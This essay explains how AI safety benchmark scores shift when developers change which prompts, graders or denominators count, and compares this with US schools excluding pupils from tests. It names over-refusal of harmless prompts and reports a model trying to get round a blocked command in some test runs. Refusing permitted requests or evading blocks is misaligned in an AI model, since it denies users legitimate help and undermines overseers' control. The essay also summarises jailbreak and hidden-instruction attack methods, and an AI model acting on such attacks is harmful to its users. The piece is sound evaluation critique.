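# When safety evaluation gains come from changing which cases are counted

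## How a safety score is built and how its cases can change

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how an AI model handles requests that could lead to harm, such as a request for help with a violent crime. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies it. Most of the results are percentages, which readers compare across models. A rise from 95% to 97% safe answers may mean that the new model is safer, but it can also happen because the developer counted different prompts. In that case, a model that behaves exactly as before gets a better score. Schools have raised their published averages in the same way, by changing which pupils' results counted.

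### From prompts to a percentage

To build a safety score, someone chooses the prompts, the model answers them, a grader labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the developer divides the number of safe answers by the number of answers counted. The grader is usually another language model that follows a written policy.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, documented each step in building and scoring a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. They began by testing about 12,000 prompts on 12 models. They kept a prompt only if at least two models gave an unsafe answer, then ranked the rest by how many models had answered safely and took the top 75 in each of eleven categories of harm. Two reviewers picked 24 from each 75, which left 264. Eight models then answered each of these prompts once in plain form and once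 as a jailbreak. The grader marked each answer on whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gave real help with it. The share of unsafe answers was 11.08% for the plain prompts and 18.65% for the jailbreaks.

Those percentages describe only the 264 prompts. Prompts that caused fewer than two of the 12 screening models to fail were excluded, so the 11.08% does not estimate how often the eight models would fail on the original 12,000.

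The unit that a score counts is a case. It can be a single prompt, a whole conversation, an attempted attack or a simulated working environment. In one test of political even-handedness Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite political sides, 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Three rates cover most of what system cards report about harmful requests:

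| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response rate | Cases in which the model's output broke no policy | All counted cases in the harmful-request test |
| Over-refusal rate | Harmless requests that the model refused | All counted harmless requests |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that obtained the forbidden behaviour | All counted attacks |

Developers use different names for the first of these. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) used "not_unsafe", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "safe completion rate". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the requested harm.

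A safe response rate means little without the over-refusal rate, because a model that refuses everything has a safe response rate of 100%. More generally, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that aggregate safety scores rise when a model refuses more indiscriminately. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the Qwen 3.5 models reached 98–99% on safety but complied with only 78–84% of borderline harmless prompts. The two rates also use separate sets of prompts, so a developer can change the cases behind one without changing the other.

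An attack success rate depends heavily on what counts as one attack. If a model withstands 99% of single attempts, the rate is 1% when each attempt is a case, but about 63% when a case is a series of 100 independent attempts and a single success counts as a breach. OpenAI uses both kinds of count in the GPT-6 Astra card. It reports an average per query for malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, and survival across all *n* attempts for multi-turn jailbreaks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing rates that are not comparable.

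### Four ways the counted cases change

The case mix is the share of the set that each kind of case makes up, by topic, language or difficulty. Developers largely decide for themselves how to choose and report it. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute.

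The most direct way to change the mix of cases is to filter them, either before or after the run. Maple and colleagues did both. They cut 12,000 prompts to 264 before the run, and afterwards they left one of their twelve attacks out of the analysis after finding a limitation in the grader, which they disclosed. Filtering after the run deserves more suspicion, since whoever removes a case may already know how the model did on it.

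Item retirement means withdrawing a test, or some of its prompts, from later reports. The usual reason is saturation, which occurs when recent models all score so high that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI dropped two tests of hidden malicious instructions from the GPT-6 Astra card for this reason. A year earlier, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) announced that OpenAI would replace its standard set of disallowed requests. Retiring easy prompts normally lowers the average score.

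The denominator can change even when the prompts and answers stay the same, because evaluators must decide whether and how to count prompts that a filter blocked before the model saw them and answers that the grader could not read. This choice can change the score greatly. In a case from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a model gives only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. It scores 100% if only readable answers count and 0.2% if all questions count. Evaluators must also decide how to count answers that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) recommends publishing their share separately instead of including them in the mean.

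A score can be ambiguous even when its denominator is stated. The GPT-5 card says that a test of factual questions measures accuracy "for attempted answers". It reports that the model gpt-5-thinking-mini had an accuracy of 0.22 and a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers, of 0.26. If both were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 1, so at least one denominator must include questions the model declined. The model got 22% of all questions right if the accuracy figure covers all questions, but only about 7% if that figure covers attempted questions and the hallucination rate covers all of them.

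Lastly, when a developer samples live traffic, the prompts can change without anyone editing a test, because users change what they ask and new kinds of users arrive. The GPT-5 card separates offline evaluation, on a fixed set of messages, from online measurement on real traffic. Online, OpenAI found that flattery and undue agreement fell by 69% among free users and by 75% among paying users after a change of model. When the rates differ between the groups, a growing share of paying users could change the overall figure even if the model treated each group as before.

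### A worked example

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 harmful prompts, a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of the 900 easy prompts and 40% of the 100 hard ones. The developer then removes 50 of the hard prompts as "ambiguous". The model had also failed on 40% of those 50.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts | Safe response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 9 failures in 900 | 40 failures in 100 | 49 failures in 1,000 | 95.1% |
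| After removal | 9 failures in 900 | 20 failures in 50 | 29 failures in 950 | 96.9% |

The model has not changed and still fails on 1% of easy prompts and 40% of hard ones. But hard prompts have gone from 10% of the test to 5.3%, which alone adds 1.8 percentage points to the safety score. The composition effect is the part of a score change that comes from the case mix rather than the model's behaviour. The change looks larger when reported as failures, because the unsafe share falls from 4.9% to 3.1%, a drop of more than a third.

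An effect of 1.8 points is about as large as the differences developers report between models. In the Claude Fable 5.1 card, for example, the new model's harmless response rate without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) is 94.67%, which is 1.7 points below Claude Opus 5's 96.34%.

The effect on the score also depends on which 50 prompts are removed. If the developer had removed all 40 hard prompts on which the model failed, plus 10 on which it succeeded, the score would have risen to 99.1%. If the model had handled all 50 removed prompts safely, the score would have dropped to 94.8%. Any of these sets of prompts could be described as "ambiguous", so the label doesn't show whether removing them raised or lowered the score. Separate failure rates for easy and hard prompts would expose the developer's original removal, because neither rate changes. They would not expose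 the removal of all 40 hard failures, which lowers the failure rate on hard prompts from 40% to zero.

### Training on the test and changing the grader

A safety score can also rise misleadingly when a developer trains a model on the test's own prompts. The cases stay the same and the model does answer them better, but the improvement does not extend to prompts it has not seen. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret because developers can train against public ones. The natural check is to test the model on new prompts. In its fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had supplied no training data.

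Changing the grader changes the labels but not the prompts or answers. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 wordings of the instructions to a single grading model. Depending on the wording, between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers counted as harmful. On average across the models tested, most of the spread came from rewording that kept the structure and framing of the instructions. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined a customer-service test whose maintainers had revised the marking criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. Re-marking 800 stored runs under the new criteria, with no change in what the models had done, flipped 77 verdicts, some in each direction. Scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

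The grader's effect on a score depends partly on the case mix, which makes it harder to sort score changes by cause. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) applied several benchmarks' scoring methods to one another's prompts. Ratings for the HarmEval prompts, which a toxicity classifier had preselected for toxic wording, varied nearly twice as much between scoring methods as ratings for the StrongREJECT prompts (a standard deviation of 0.197 against 0.107).

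The MLCommons figures also suggest that a grader's accuracy depends on the answers it grades. Measured against human labels, the benchmark's grader passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. It must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark itself, because a grader with those error rates would report at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, and the published share under attack was 18.65%. Perhaps more of the benchmark's answers were plain refusals, which are easier to grade. A developer who changes the prompts may therefore change the grader's accuracy without changing the grader.

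### When a better test breaks the comparison

Test makers often have good reasons to change their cases. Some prompts turn out to have wrong answer keys, policies change, and saturated tests stop being useful. But the new score still isn't comparable with the old one. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) corrected a test of office tasks for AI agents and ran the same model, GPT-4, on both versions. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old test and 57% on the corrected one. The corrections changed the wording or answer key of only 8% of the tasks, or about 14% including tasks with fairer marking. The corrected test is better, but anyone who compared a 2026 score with a 2024 score would credit the newer model with eight points that came from the corrections. Running one unchanged model on both versions of a test, as this paper did, is a bridge run.

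Some test makers state in their releases which scores can be compared. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, allows comparison only within a version or with a later version that added models and changed nothing else. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. Maple and colleagues give a similar warning about their own headline result. The models, prompts, attacks and grader all changed between versions 0.5 and 1.0 of their benchmark, so the difference between the two scores does not by itself show a gain in safety. The average rise in unsafe answers under attack was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0, but among the three smaller models in version 1.0 it was still about 21 points.

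The same caution applies when a score gets worse. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gave Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76%. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% on a metric with the same name. Anthropic notes in the later card that older models' results differ from those in previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates", so the four-point fall is not by itself evidence that the newer model is less safe. Comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 in the same table gives much firmer evidence of a decline. Anthropic traces most of that 1.7-point gap to questions about illegal drugs, where Claude Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then provide related practical detail.

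## What research on schools found when the tested pupils changed

In the 1980s and 1990s, American states began to publish each school's test results and to reward or penalise schools for them. New York, Texas and Florida all left many pupils in special education out of the published figures, and Texas and Florida also left out some who were still learning English. Schools could therefore raise their ratings by exempting pupils as well as by teaching them better. If 68 of a school's 100 pupils will pass and a better rating requires 70%, the school can teach two more pupils to pass, or it can exempt three who would fail, so that 68 of 97 pass (70.1%).

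The test pool is the set of pupils whose scores count towards the published result, like the counted cases in a safety benchmark. A gain that comes from shrinking the pool is a composition effect. School records show that a pupil became exempt but rarely show why, and a child newly classified as disabled may well have a disability. To find out whether the tests influenced classification, researchers needed comparisons in which honest diagnosis alone would produce no difference.

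### Pupils compared with their own earlier records

Florida introduced a statewide test in 1996–97 to identify low-performing schools. The state counted the scores of pupils with speech or language impairments but not those of pupils with most other disabilities, including specific learning disabilities. *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (Figlio and Getzler, 2002) examined whether schools responded by moving weak pupils into the uncounted categories. The study used records for every pupil from kindergarten to grade 8 in six large counties from 1991–92 to 1998–99, about 4.3 million pupil-years.

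Their model compares each pupil with the same pupil's record in other years. This removes the effect of anything that stays constant about a pupil, such as family background, so the result depends on pupils whose classification changed around the time the test was introduced. The model estimates that the chance of a pupil having an uncounted disability rose by 5.6 percentage points when testing began. This figure is too high to take at face value, because the raw share of such pupils rose by only 3.5 points over the whole period, from 7.3% to 10.8%, and 1.5 points of that rise came before the test.

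When Figlio and Getzler allowed for a steady upward trend, the estimate for better-off pupils fell from 3.6 points to 1.0, but the estimate for pupils poor enough to qualify for free school lunches was still about 4.9. The gap of 3.9 points between the two groups remained when each was given its own trend, although it shrank to 1.6 in the two counties that had earlier test scores. Schools in those two counties were also more likely to reclassify pupils who had scored badly in maths the year before.

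The timing by grade is a simpler check. Grade 4 was the first grade whose results had consequences for the school, so a school reacting to the test would reclassify pupils just before it. The move from grade 3 to grade 4 was the only one in the elementary years at which the reclassification rate rose. Among poor pupils without an uncounted disability in grade 3, the share who had one a year later rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. There was no change among better-off pupils. A general trend towards diagnosing more disabilities would be unlikely to affect only one grade and one income group. But half a point is far below 4.9 points, so these results are better evidence that schools changed which pupils were counted than of how much they did so. Figlio and Getzler did not estimate how much the reclassification raised any school's score.

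### Groups of pupils within the same school

In Texas, a school's rating depended on the pass rate of all its pupils and, from 1994, on separate pass rates for White, Hispanic, Black and economically disadvantaged pupils. A low pass rate in one group could keep the school from getting a better rating. A school therefore had more to gain from exempting a pupil in that group than from exempting one in a group whose pass rate was already high enough.

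Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, based their test on this difference. They used the previous year's scores to predict which groups would fall short, then compared changes in exemptions between groups in the same school and the same year. This controls for anything that affected the whole school, such as a new head teacher or a larger budget. The sample covered 11,026 school-years between 1995 and 1998.

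Cullen and Reback found that exemption rates rose by 0.6 percentage points more in groups likely to hold their school back than in other groups. The estimate rose to 1.7 points when they compared years in which a group was holding its school back with years in which it was not. It was 2.3 points for Hispanic pupils and 3.9 for Black pupils, which inflated their exemption rates by up to 7% and 14% respectively. They found no similar effect for White pupils.

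Cullen and Reback calculated how each school's potential gain from extra exemptions changed from one year to the next. Schools with a strong new incentive were about 11% more likely to increase their exemptions, mainly through special education and absence on the day of the test. But a larger incentive did not lead to a larger increase. They describe the overall result as "a moderate degree of strategic behavior".

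Exemptions seem unlikely to explain most of Texas's reported progress. Between 1994 and 1998, the average maths pass rate rose from 41% to 73% among Black pupils and from 52% to 81% among Hispanic pupils. The overall exemption rate fell over most of that time, partly because Texas tightened its rule on who counted as new to a district. About a quarter of all pupils were already outside the tested pool. By a rough calculation, if a school exempted a further 3.9 of every 100 Black pupils, and all of them would have failed, the group's pass rate would rise by two to four points, depending on where it started, compared with the reported gain of 32 points. Repeated exemptions could add up over several years, but the falling exemption rate limits how much.

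Evidence from other states is also mixed. Cullen and Reback cite a comparison of states in which the economists Hanushek and Raymond found no link between strong accountability policies and special-education rates after allowing for existing trends.

### Schools on either side of a pass mark

In 1999 Florida began grading schools from A to F. If a school received two Fs within four years, its pupils could leave with vouchers, and the school lost the state funding that went with them. *Vouchers, Responses, and the Test-Taking Population* (Chakrabarti, 2011) compared schools that narrowly received an F with schools that narrowly avoided one.

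All the schools in the main sample had missed the minimum standard in both reading and maths, so their grade depended on writing. A school got a D if at least 50% of its pupils reached the writing standard, and an F otherwise. Schools at 49% and 51% are nearly alike, but only the school at 49% faced the direct threat of vouchers. Comparing schools just above and below a cutoff in this way is called a regression discontinuity design. Schools often recover after an unusually bad year, whatever they do, but that should happen equally on both sides of the cutoff, so the comparison avoids the common error of mistaking this recovery for an effect of the threat.

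Florida did not count pupils who had spent less than two years in English classes for non-native speakers. The table gives the estimated gap between F and D schools in the share of all pupils placed in that group, with standard errors in brackets. The later estimates also adjust for the schools' pupil intake and spending.

| Grade | Before the programme (1999) | First year after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 points (0.18) | 0.29 points (0.23) |
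| 3 | 0.30 points (0.20) | 0.36 points (0.18) |
| 4 | 0.24 points (0.22) | 0.31 points (0.12) |
| 5 | 0.30 points (0.18) | 0.27 points (0.25) |

Chakrabarti concludes that the threatened schools reclassified pupils in grade 4, which took the reading and writing tests, and in grade 3, whose pupils would take them a year later. These are the only statistically significant results in the right-hand column, and the grade 3 result is significant only at the 10% level. But in both grades the gap was already nearly as large before the programme existed, though those earlier estimates were too uncertain to be significant. Grade 2, which took none of the tests, also shows a similar gap after the programme began. With about 120 schools per estimate, strategic reclassification is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

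Chakrabarti found no significant increase in special education. One likely reason is that classifying a pupil was difficult and expensive. Parents and a group of experts had to approve each classification, and the school then had to provide extra services. The separate McKay Scholarships programme, which also began in 1999, let any disabled pupil take a voucher to another school, so a school that classified a weak pupil as disabled risked losing the pupil and the money. Figlio and Getzler's data end in 1998–99, before these scholarships, which may explain why they found reclassification into special education in the same state. However, Chakrabarti did not directly test whether these factors deterred schools, and the special-education estimates are imprecise. The first-year figure was 0.70% of enrolment with a standard error of 0.57, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the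 one for English learners.

### Scores with the excluded pupils put back

The most direct way to measure how much of a gain came from a change in which pupils were tested is to recalculate the average with the missing pupils included. Richard Allington and Anne McGill-Franzen did this for a group of New York schools. Viadero (1993) described their work in *Study Provides Data Showing Ill Effects of ‘High Stakes’ Tests*, an article for the newspaper Education Week.

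The researchers followed 12 elementary schools over a decade in which the state began publishing report cards based partly on a grade 3 reading test. The share of pupils newly identified as disabled each year rose from 2.1% to 3.5%, and rose most in schools that reported better scores. Schools also held more children back before grade 3, often in an extra "transitional" year, which delayed their test. In one school, nearly half the kindergarten class went into a transitional year.

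For seven of the schools, Allington and McGill-Franzen found the reading scores of pupils whom the school had held back or classified as disabled. They used whatever standardised test each child had taken at the end of the fourth year of school, adjusted the scores to make them comparable, and recalculated the averages with these pupils included. In virtually every school that had reported a substantial improvement, the whole gain disappeared.

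Larry Waite, a state official, disputed that the testing programme had encouraged exclusion, pointing out that special-education enrolment was rising across the country and that New York's rate was still below the national average. That is a fair objection to a claim about motives, but the recalculation doesn't depend on motives. Even if a school had classified every child in good faith, its published average would still have risen because it included fewer weak readers. The study's weaknesses are its sample of only seven schools and its reliance on adjusted scores from different tests.

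Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008), in *Accountability Texas-style*, compared scores on two tests in a large urban district in Texas, using records on about 270,000 pupils from 1995 to 2002. The state test determined school ratings. The district also gave the Stanford Achievement Test, which had no effect on ratings. If pupils had really learned more, scores on both tests should have risen.

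State test scores rose sharply, but Stanford scores improved only between 1997 and 1998, stayed roughly flat until 2001 and then fell. In 1997–98, about 93% of elementary and middle school pupils took the Stanford maths test or its Spanish version, compared with 81% for the state maths test. Pupils who missed the English version of the state test had significantly lower Stanford scores than those who took it. When the district cut exemptions in 1998–99, average state scores dropped, as one would expect if the previously exempt pupils were weaker. Scores then recovered while the share of pupils with no recorded score grew, from 2% in 1995–96 to 10% in 2000–01.

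These figures show that exclusion raised the level of the state scores, but they are less clear about whether it contributed to the gain. The share of pupils included in the reported English scores rose from 72% in 1996 to 78% in 2002, so exclusion was falling for much of the time that scores improved. Exclusion could still have produced part of the gain if the pupils left out were increasingly weak compared with the rest. Teachers may also have concentrated on the content and format of the state test, which would raise scores on that test alone. Comparing two averages cannot separate these explanations, because the tests differ in both their questions and who took them.

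The district's high schools excluded pupils more harshly. Ratings depended on a grade 10 exam, and schools held back as many as 31% of pupils in grade 9. Some of these pupils later skipped to grade 11 or 12 and never took the exam in the year it counted. Across 24 high schools, a rise of seven percentage points in the share held back predicted a rise of one point out of 100 in the average maths score. This is a correlation between changes in the same schools, supported by interviews in which staff described the practice. It is less certain whether the state's testing system started the practice. Cullen and Reback note that Carnoy and colleagues found the statewide rise in pupils held back had begun before the rating system.

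A later change in the Texas rules allowed a cleaner test. In 1999 the state began to count the scores of special-education pupils, but schools could still excuse them from the exam. In *Included To Be Excluded*, Choi compared schools that had many such pupils with schools that had few, before and after the change. For every additional ten percentage points in a school's share of special-education pupils, participation among those pupils fell by about seven points. Schools excused the weakest pupils first. Average scores among those who still took the exam rose by about 0.1 standard deviations, which would normally be taken as a modest improvement. When Choi compared each pupil's scores with the same pupil's earlier scores, the gain disappeared, which shows that the apparent improvement came from a change in who took the exam. This comparison could not measure what the excused pupils learned,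 because it needs scores from both periods.

Texas banned most of these exemptions in 2001 and introduced an alternative test for special-education pupils, but the new test did not count towards ratings at first. According to Choi, schools moved weak pupils into it and participation in the main exam did not recover. Choi also argues that Cullen and Reback may have found only moderate effects because they had to infer the pressure on each school from a model, and those estimates could have been inaccurate.

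Researchers still disagree about how much Texas pupils learned. Education Next's *Taking Measure* cites research by the organisation RAND that found Texas and North Carolina made larger gains than any other state between 1990 and 1997, after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds. Those gains were on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test on which schools had little at stake, although it too has excluded some pupils. Other RAND research suggests that Texas's own test overstated how much pupils learned. Both findings can be true, because pupils may have made real progress that the state test exaggerated.

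Estimates of exclusion's contribution therefore range from a few points to the entire gain, but they concern different populations. Allington and McGill-Franzen studied a few schools with unusual improvements, and Choi studied only special-education pupils. Exclusion can change the average much less across a whole state, where most pupils remain in the tested pool.

### Phelps's objection to blaming high stakes

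Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that lax test security inflates scores, whereas much of this literature assumes that the cause is the important consequences attached to them. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1987 a physician, John Cannell, found that every American state was reporting that its elementary pupils scored above the national average. Phelps points out that all but one of the tests Cannell examined had low stakes by current definitions, although researchers often cite Cannell's finding as evidence against high-stakes testing. School districts bought these tests, ran them with no outside supervision, could look at the questions in advance and often reused them from year to year.

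Phelps measured inflation by how far a state's average stood above the national midpoint. States with high-stakes tests were 6.1 percentage points above it and the others about 12. But some states have stronger pupils, so Phelps adjusted for this using federal test results. The order then reversed, with inflation of 11.4 points in high-stakes states and 8.2 in the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Inflation averaged 10.6 points in states with lax test security and 8.9 in states with tight security.

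Phelps admits that the measure is rough, and the figures are weak support for either side. Across 18 states, the gap between lax and tight security is 1.7 points, smaller than the 3.2-point gap between high and low stakes that Phelps treats as unconvincing. But the figures do show that Cannell's results are poor evidence against high-stakes testing.

The objection does little to weaken the exclusion studies, because a smaller test pool raises the average regardless of the school's reasons or the test's security. But the objection is still useful for judging AI benchmarks. A developer may want a good safety score even if it faces no formal penalty for a poor one, much as school superintendents wanted good news to announce. The conditions that Phelps blames also apply when a company writes, runs and grades its own tests.

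### Where the comparison with AI tests breaks down

Schools can harm pupils by excluding them. Choi found that the 1999 rule change lowered special-education pupils' graduation rate by 0.7 percentage points, and their employment rate at ages 25 to 29 by 1.2 points, for every ten additional percentage points in their share of a high school's pupils. The harm fell mainly on pupils with low earlier scores, whom schools were also most likely to exclude. Removing a prompt from a benchmark harms no one in this way, though people who rely on the resulting score may be harmed later.

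Schools that excluded pupils from testing also needed parents' agreement, paid for extra teaching and, in Texas, risked an audit if exemptions looked excessive. Federal law later required schools to test at least 95% of pupils. A developer can delete a prompt with almost no effort or expense and without asking anyone, so the effect sizes from Florida and Texas can't be used to estimate how often developers change their tests or how much their scores change as a result.

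The methods carry over better, and AI evaluators have an easier task in one respect. Pupils cannot retake last year's test as they were then, because they are a year older, have had more teaching and may remember the questions. Researchers therefore had to look for pass marks, rule changes and second tests. A developer that has kept an old model can do a bridge run at any time, even with prompts it has since removed, because the model will not have learned anything since. The model's answers may vary between runs, but repeating the run measures that variation. A developer can also produce missing results by running the old model, whereas Allington and McGill-Franzen had to piece them together from whatever tests the children had taken.

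Figlio and Getzler, Cullen and Reback, and Choi all used confidential or restricted records that covered both counted and excluded pupils. But outsiders who read a system card usually have only the published rates, with no record of the prompts the developer removed or how the old and new models performed on them.

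## Listing what changed between two published reports

Readers of a system card who can't see the test prompts can still list every difference the developer has disclosed between the test behind the old score and the test behind the new one. An audit starts with this list, or ledger, because it shows which changes could have affected the score. Compiling it requires both system cards, and often the cards published between them.

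### The columns of the ledger

Each line holds one change. The columns are:

- the kind of change: cases added, dropped, merged, split or renamed; the unit of count; the grader; the languages; or the configuration of the model
- the test before and after
- which older models have a score on the new test, and who ran them
- what the developer did not disclose

Configuration means everything apart from the model itself that can affect its answers, such as the system prompt, the time allowed for reasoning and any extra safeguards. A renamed category needs a line even if nothing else about it changed, because otherwise it looks as if one test was dropped and another was added. The column on older models is the most useful, because a model with scores on both tests can provide a bridge run.

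### Where developers put the information

Some of this information is easy to find. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, Anthropic opened the section on single prompts with a list of three changes to the test. But the languages and the warning about older models' results are in notes under the tables, and for most methods Anthropic refers readers to the card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

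OpenAI also puts important details in notes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports in a note under a results table that two categories were merged. The GPT-6 Astra card defines the denominator for one test under a chart. The test checks whether an AI agent follows improper instructions on a message board, and the rates cover only runs in which the model found the board. Those made up at least 96% of runs for most models but 76% for GPT-6 Luna.

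Change logs matter because a card can change after publication. OpenAI made six entries in the Astra card's log within four weeks. On 22 September 2026, it replaced GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores, which came from a misconfigured run, so anyone who copied them earlier has different numbers. The same day, it added results for "slightly updated" versions of five alignment tests. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a blocked command in 7.3% of runs, compared with 5% in the original version. OpenAI did not explain what it had updated, and some of the difference may be chance. The ledger should record each card's date as well as its title.

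### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

This list covers the main tests of harmful requests and attacks. OpenAI published the first card in August 2025 and the second in September 2026. It ran the older models itself.

| Kind of change | Before | After | Older models on the new test | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases dropped | Standard set and the harder Production Benchmarks | Production Benchmarks only | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | Astra's score on the standard set |
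| Cases merged | Separate hate and harassment categories | One category since July 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | Number of conversations from each |
| Cases renamed | "Violence" | "Gore" since July 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | Nothing, if only the name changed, as OpenAI states |
| Cases added | – | Tests for users under 18 and for agents using tools | GPT-5.6 Sol | Number of cases |
| Grader | Output must break no policy | Response and actions must break no policy | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | Changes to the grader's instructions |
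| Cases replaced | Known jailbreaks added to harmful requests | Prompts written by attacking models, and attackers that adapt over several turns | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's score on the old jailbreaks |
| Cases replaced | Hidden instructions in browsing, tool and coding tasks | Attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's score on the old tasks |
| Languages | "Multiple languages" | Not stated | – | Which languages, and the share of each |

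The main metric's definition changed along with its name, which readers could easily miss. "Safe completion rate" covers the model's actions as well as its output, which was all that "not_unsafe" covered. A model that writes a harmless reply while taking a harmful action could pass under the old definition but not the new one.

The list of changes also depends on cards from the year between the two reports. OpenAI explained the merged and renamed categories in its July 2026 card. That card also includes scores for the two tests of hidden instructions that OpenAI later dropped as saturated, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.910 on one of them.

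The intermediate cards can also connect two distant scores. On HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians for quality and safety, the July card lists length-adjusted scores of 46.2 for GPT-5 and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The September card lists 60.5 again for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra. Both tables give the same scores for the four models they share, and the formula for adjusting scores by length is also the same. A reader can therefore compare 46.2 with 64.7 more safely than most scores a year apart. However, OpenAI may have just copied the old results, so the match is weaker evidence than a new run would be.

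### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on 15 topics in seven languages, with a main set of about 6,000 handwritten prompts. The first ledger lists what Anthropic changed for Mythos Preview, which it tested in the same seven languages.

| Kind of change | Before | After | Who ran Opus 4.6 on the new test | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases added | No category for illegal drugs | New category | Anthropic | Number of prompts |
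| Cases split | Self-harm and disordered eating together | Two sets | Anthropic | Size of each set |
| Cases merged | Child grooming and sexualisation apart | One set, matched to a revised policy | Anthropic | Which prompts changed |
| Number of cases | 5,000 harder prompts per category | 1,000 per category | Anthropic | How it chose the 1,000 |
| Grader | One for long conversations on suicide and self-harm | Two, with more attention to crisis referrals | Anthropic | Old answers marked by the new graders |
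| Cases added | Malicious coding tasks | 12 harder tasks added | Anthropic | Score without the 12 |
| Grader | Outside test of hidden instructions | Grading errors corrected | Gray Swan, a security-testing company | Size of the correction |

The second ledger runs from Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

| Kind of change | Before | After | Older models on the new test | Not disclosed |
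|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One overall result, system prompt not stated | Separate results without a system prompt and on claude.ai, the consumer chat service | Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5; Mythos 5 without a system prompt only | Mythos Preview in the new settings |
| Cases and grader | Earlier conversations on influence operations | 16 new scenarios with 10 conversations each; partial help now counts as harmful | Mythos 5 | Effect of the new marking rule alone |
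| Cases and unit of count | Gray Swan's old test: 19 scenarios, up to 100 attempts | Gray Swan's new test: 37 scenarios, up to 15 attempts | Opus 5, Fable 5 | Fable 5.1's score on the old test |
| Configuration | Only the tested model's answers count | Answers from an older model that takes over blocked requests also count | Opus 5, Fable 5 | Results with the takeover switched off |

Anthropic states that it used 16 policy areas for Fable 5.1. That matches the first ledger if each named topic counted as one area, because the drugs category and the split each add one to the original 15 and the merger removes one. The prompts within each area could still have changed.

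Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on its harmful-request tests, but it compared Fable 5.1 with four later models. The two tables share no models, so the difference between Mythos Preview's 97.84% and Fable 5.1's 94.67% means little without the system cards published in between.

### What developers state about comparability

OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards, except for older models that appear in the new table. It used almost the same wording in July 2026. The exception is sound because models in one table should have faced the same prompts and grader. But OpenAI takes the older models' scores from their latest versions, which may differ from the versions it tested at launch.

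Versions of a model that share a name can score very differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant in one table. On the gore category, the original scored 0.604, the May version 0.797 and the June version 0.827. If "GPT-5.5 Instant" has a higher score in a later card, the model may have changed while the test stayed the same. A bridge run therefore needs the same version on both tests. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" is also ambiguous, because in August ChatGPT switched to a new version while OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, kept the July one.

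Anthropic's explanations have become less specific. The Opus 4.6 card attributes changes in older models' results to "the inclusion of new prompts and languages". The Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1 cards attribute such changes to "routine evaluation updates", which could mean new prompts, a new grader or both.

After such updates, the harmless response rate for Opus 4.6 fell from 99.64% in its own card to 99.27% in the one for Mythos Preview, so its share of harmful responses roughly doubled, from 0.36% to 0.73%. On the harder prompts, where Anthropic reported no change except a smaller number of cases, the same model scored 99.18% and then 99.19%. The drop therefore seems more likely to come from the changed categories, especially the new one on drugs, than from random variation between runs. Mythos Preview scored 97.84%, 1.4 points below Opus 4.6 on the same test and 1.8 points below the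 Opus 4.6 score in the older card.

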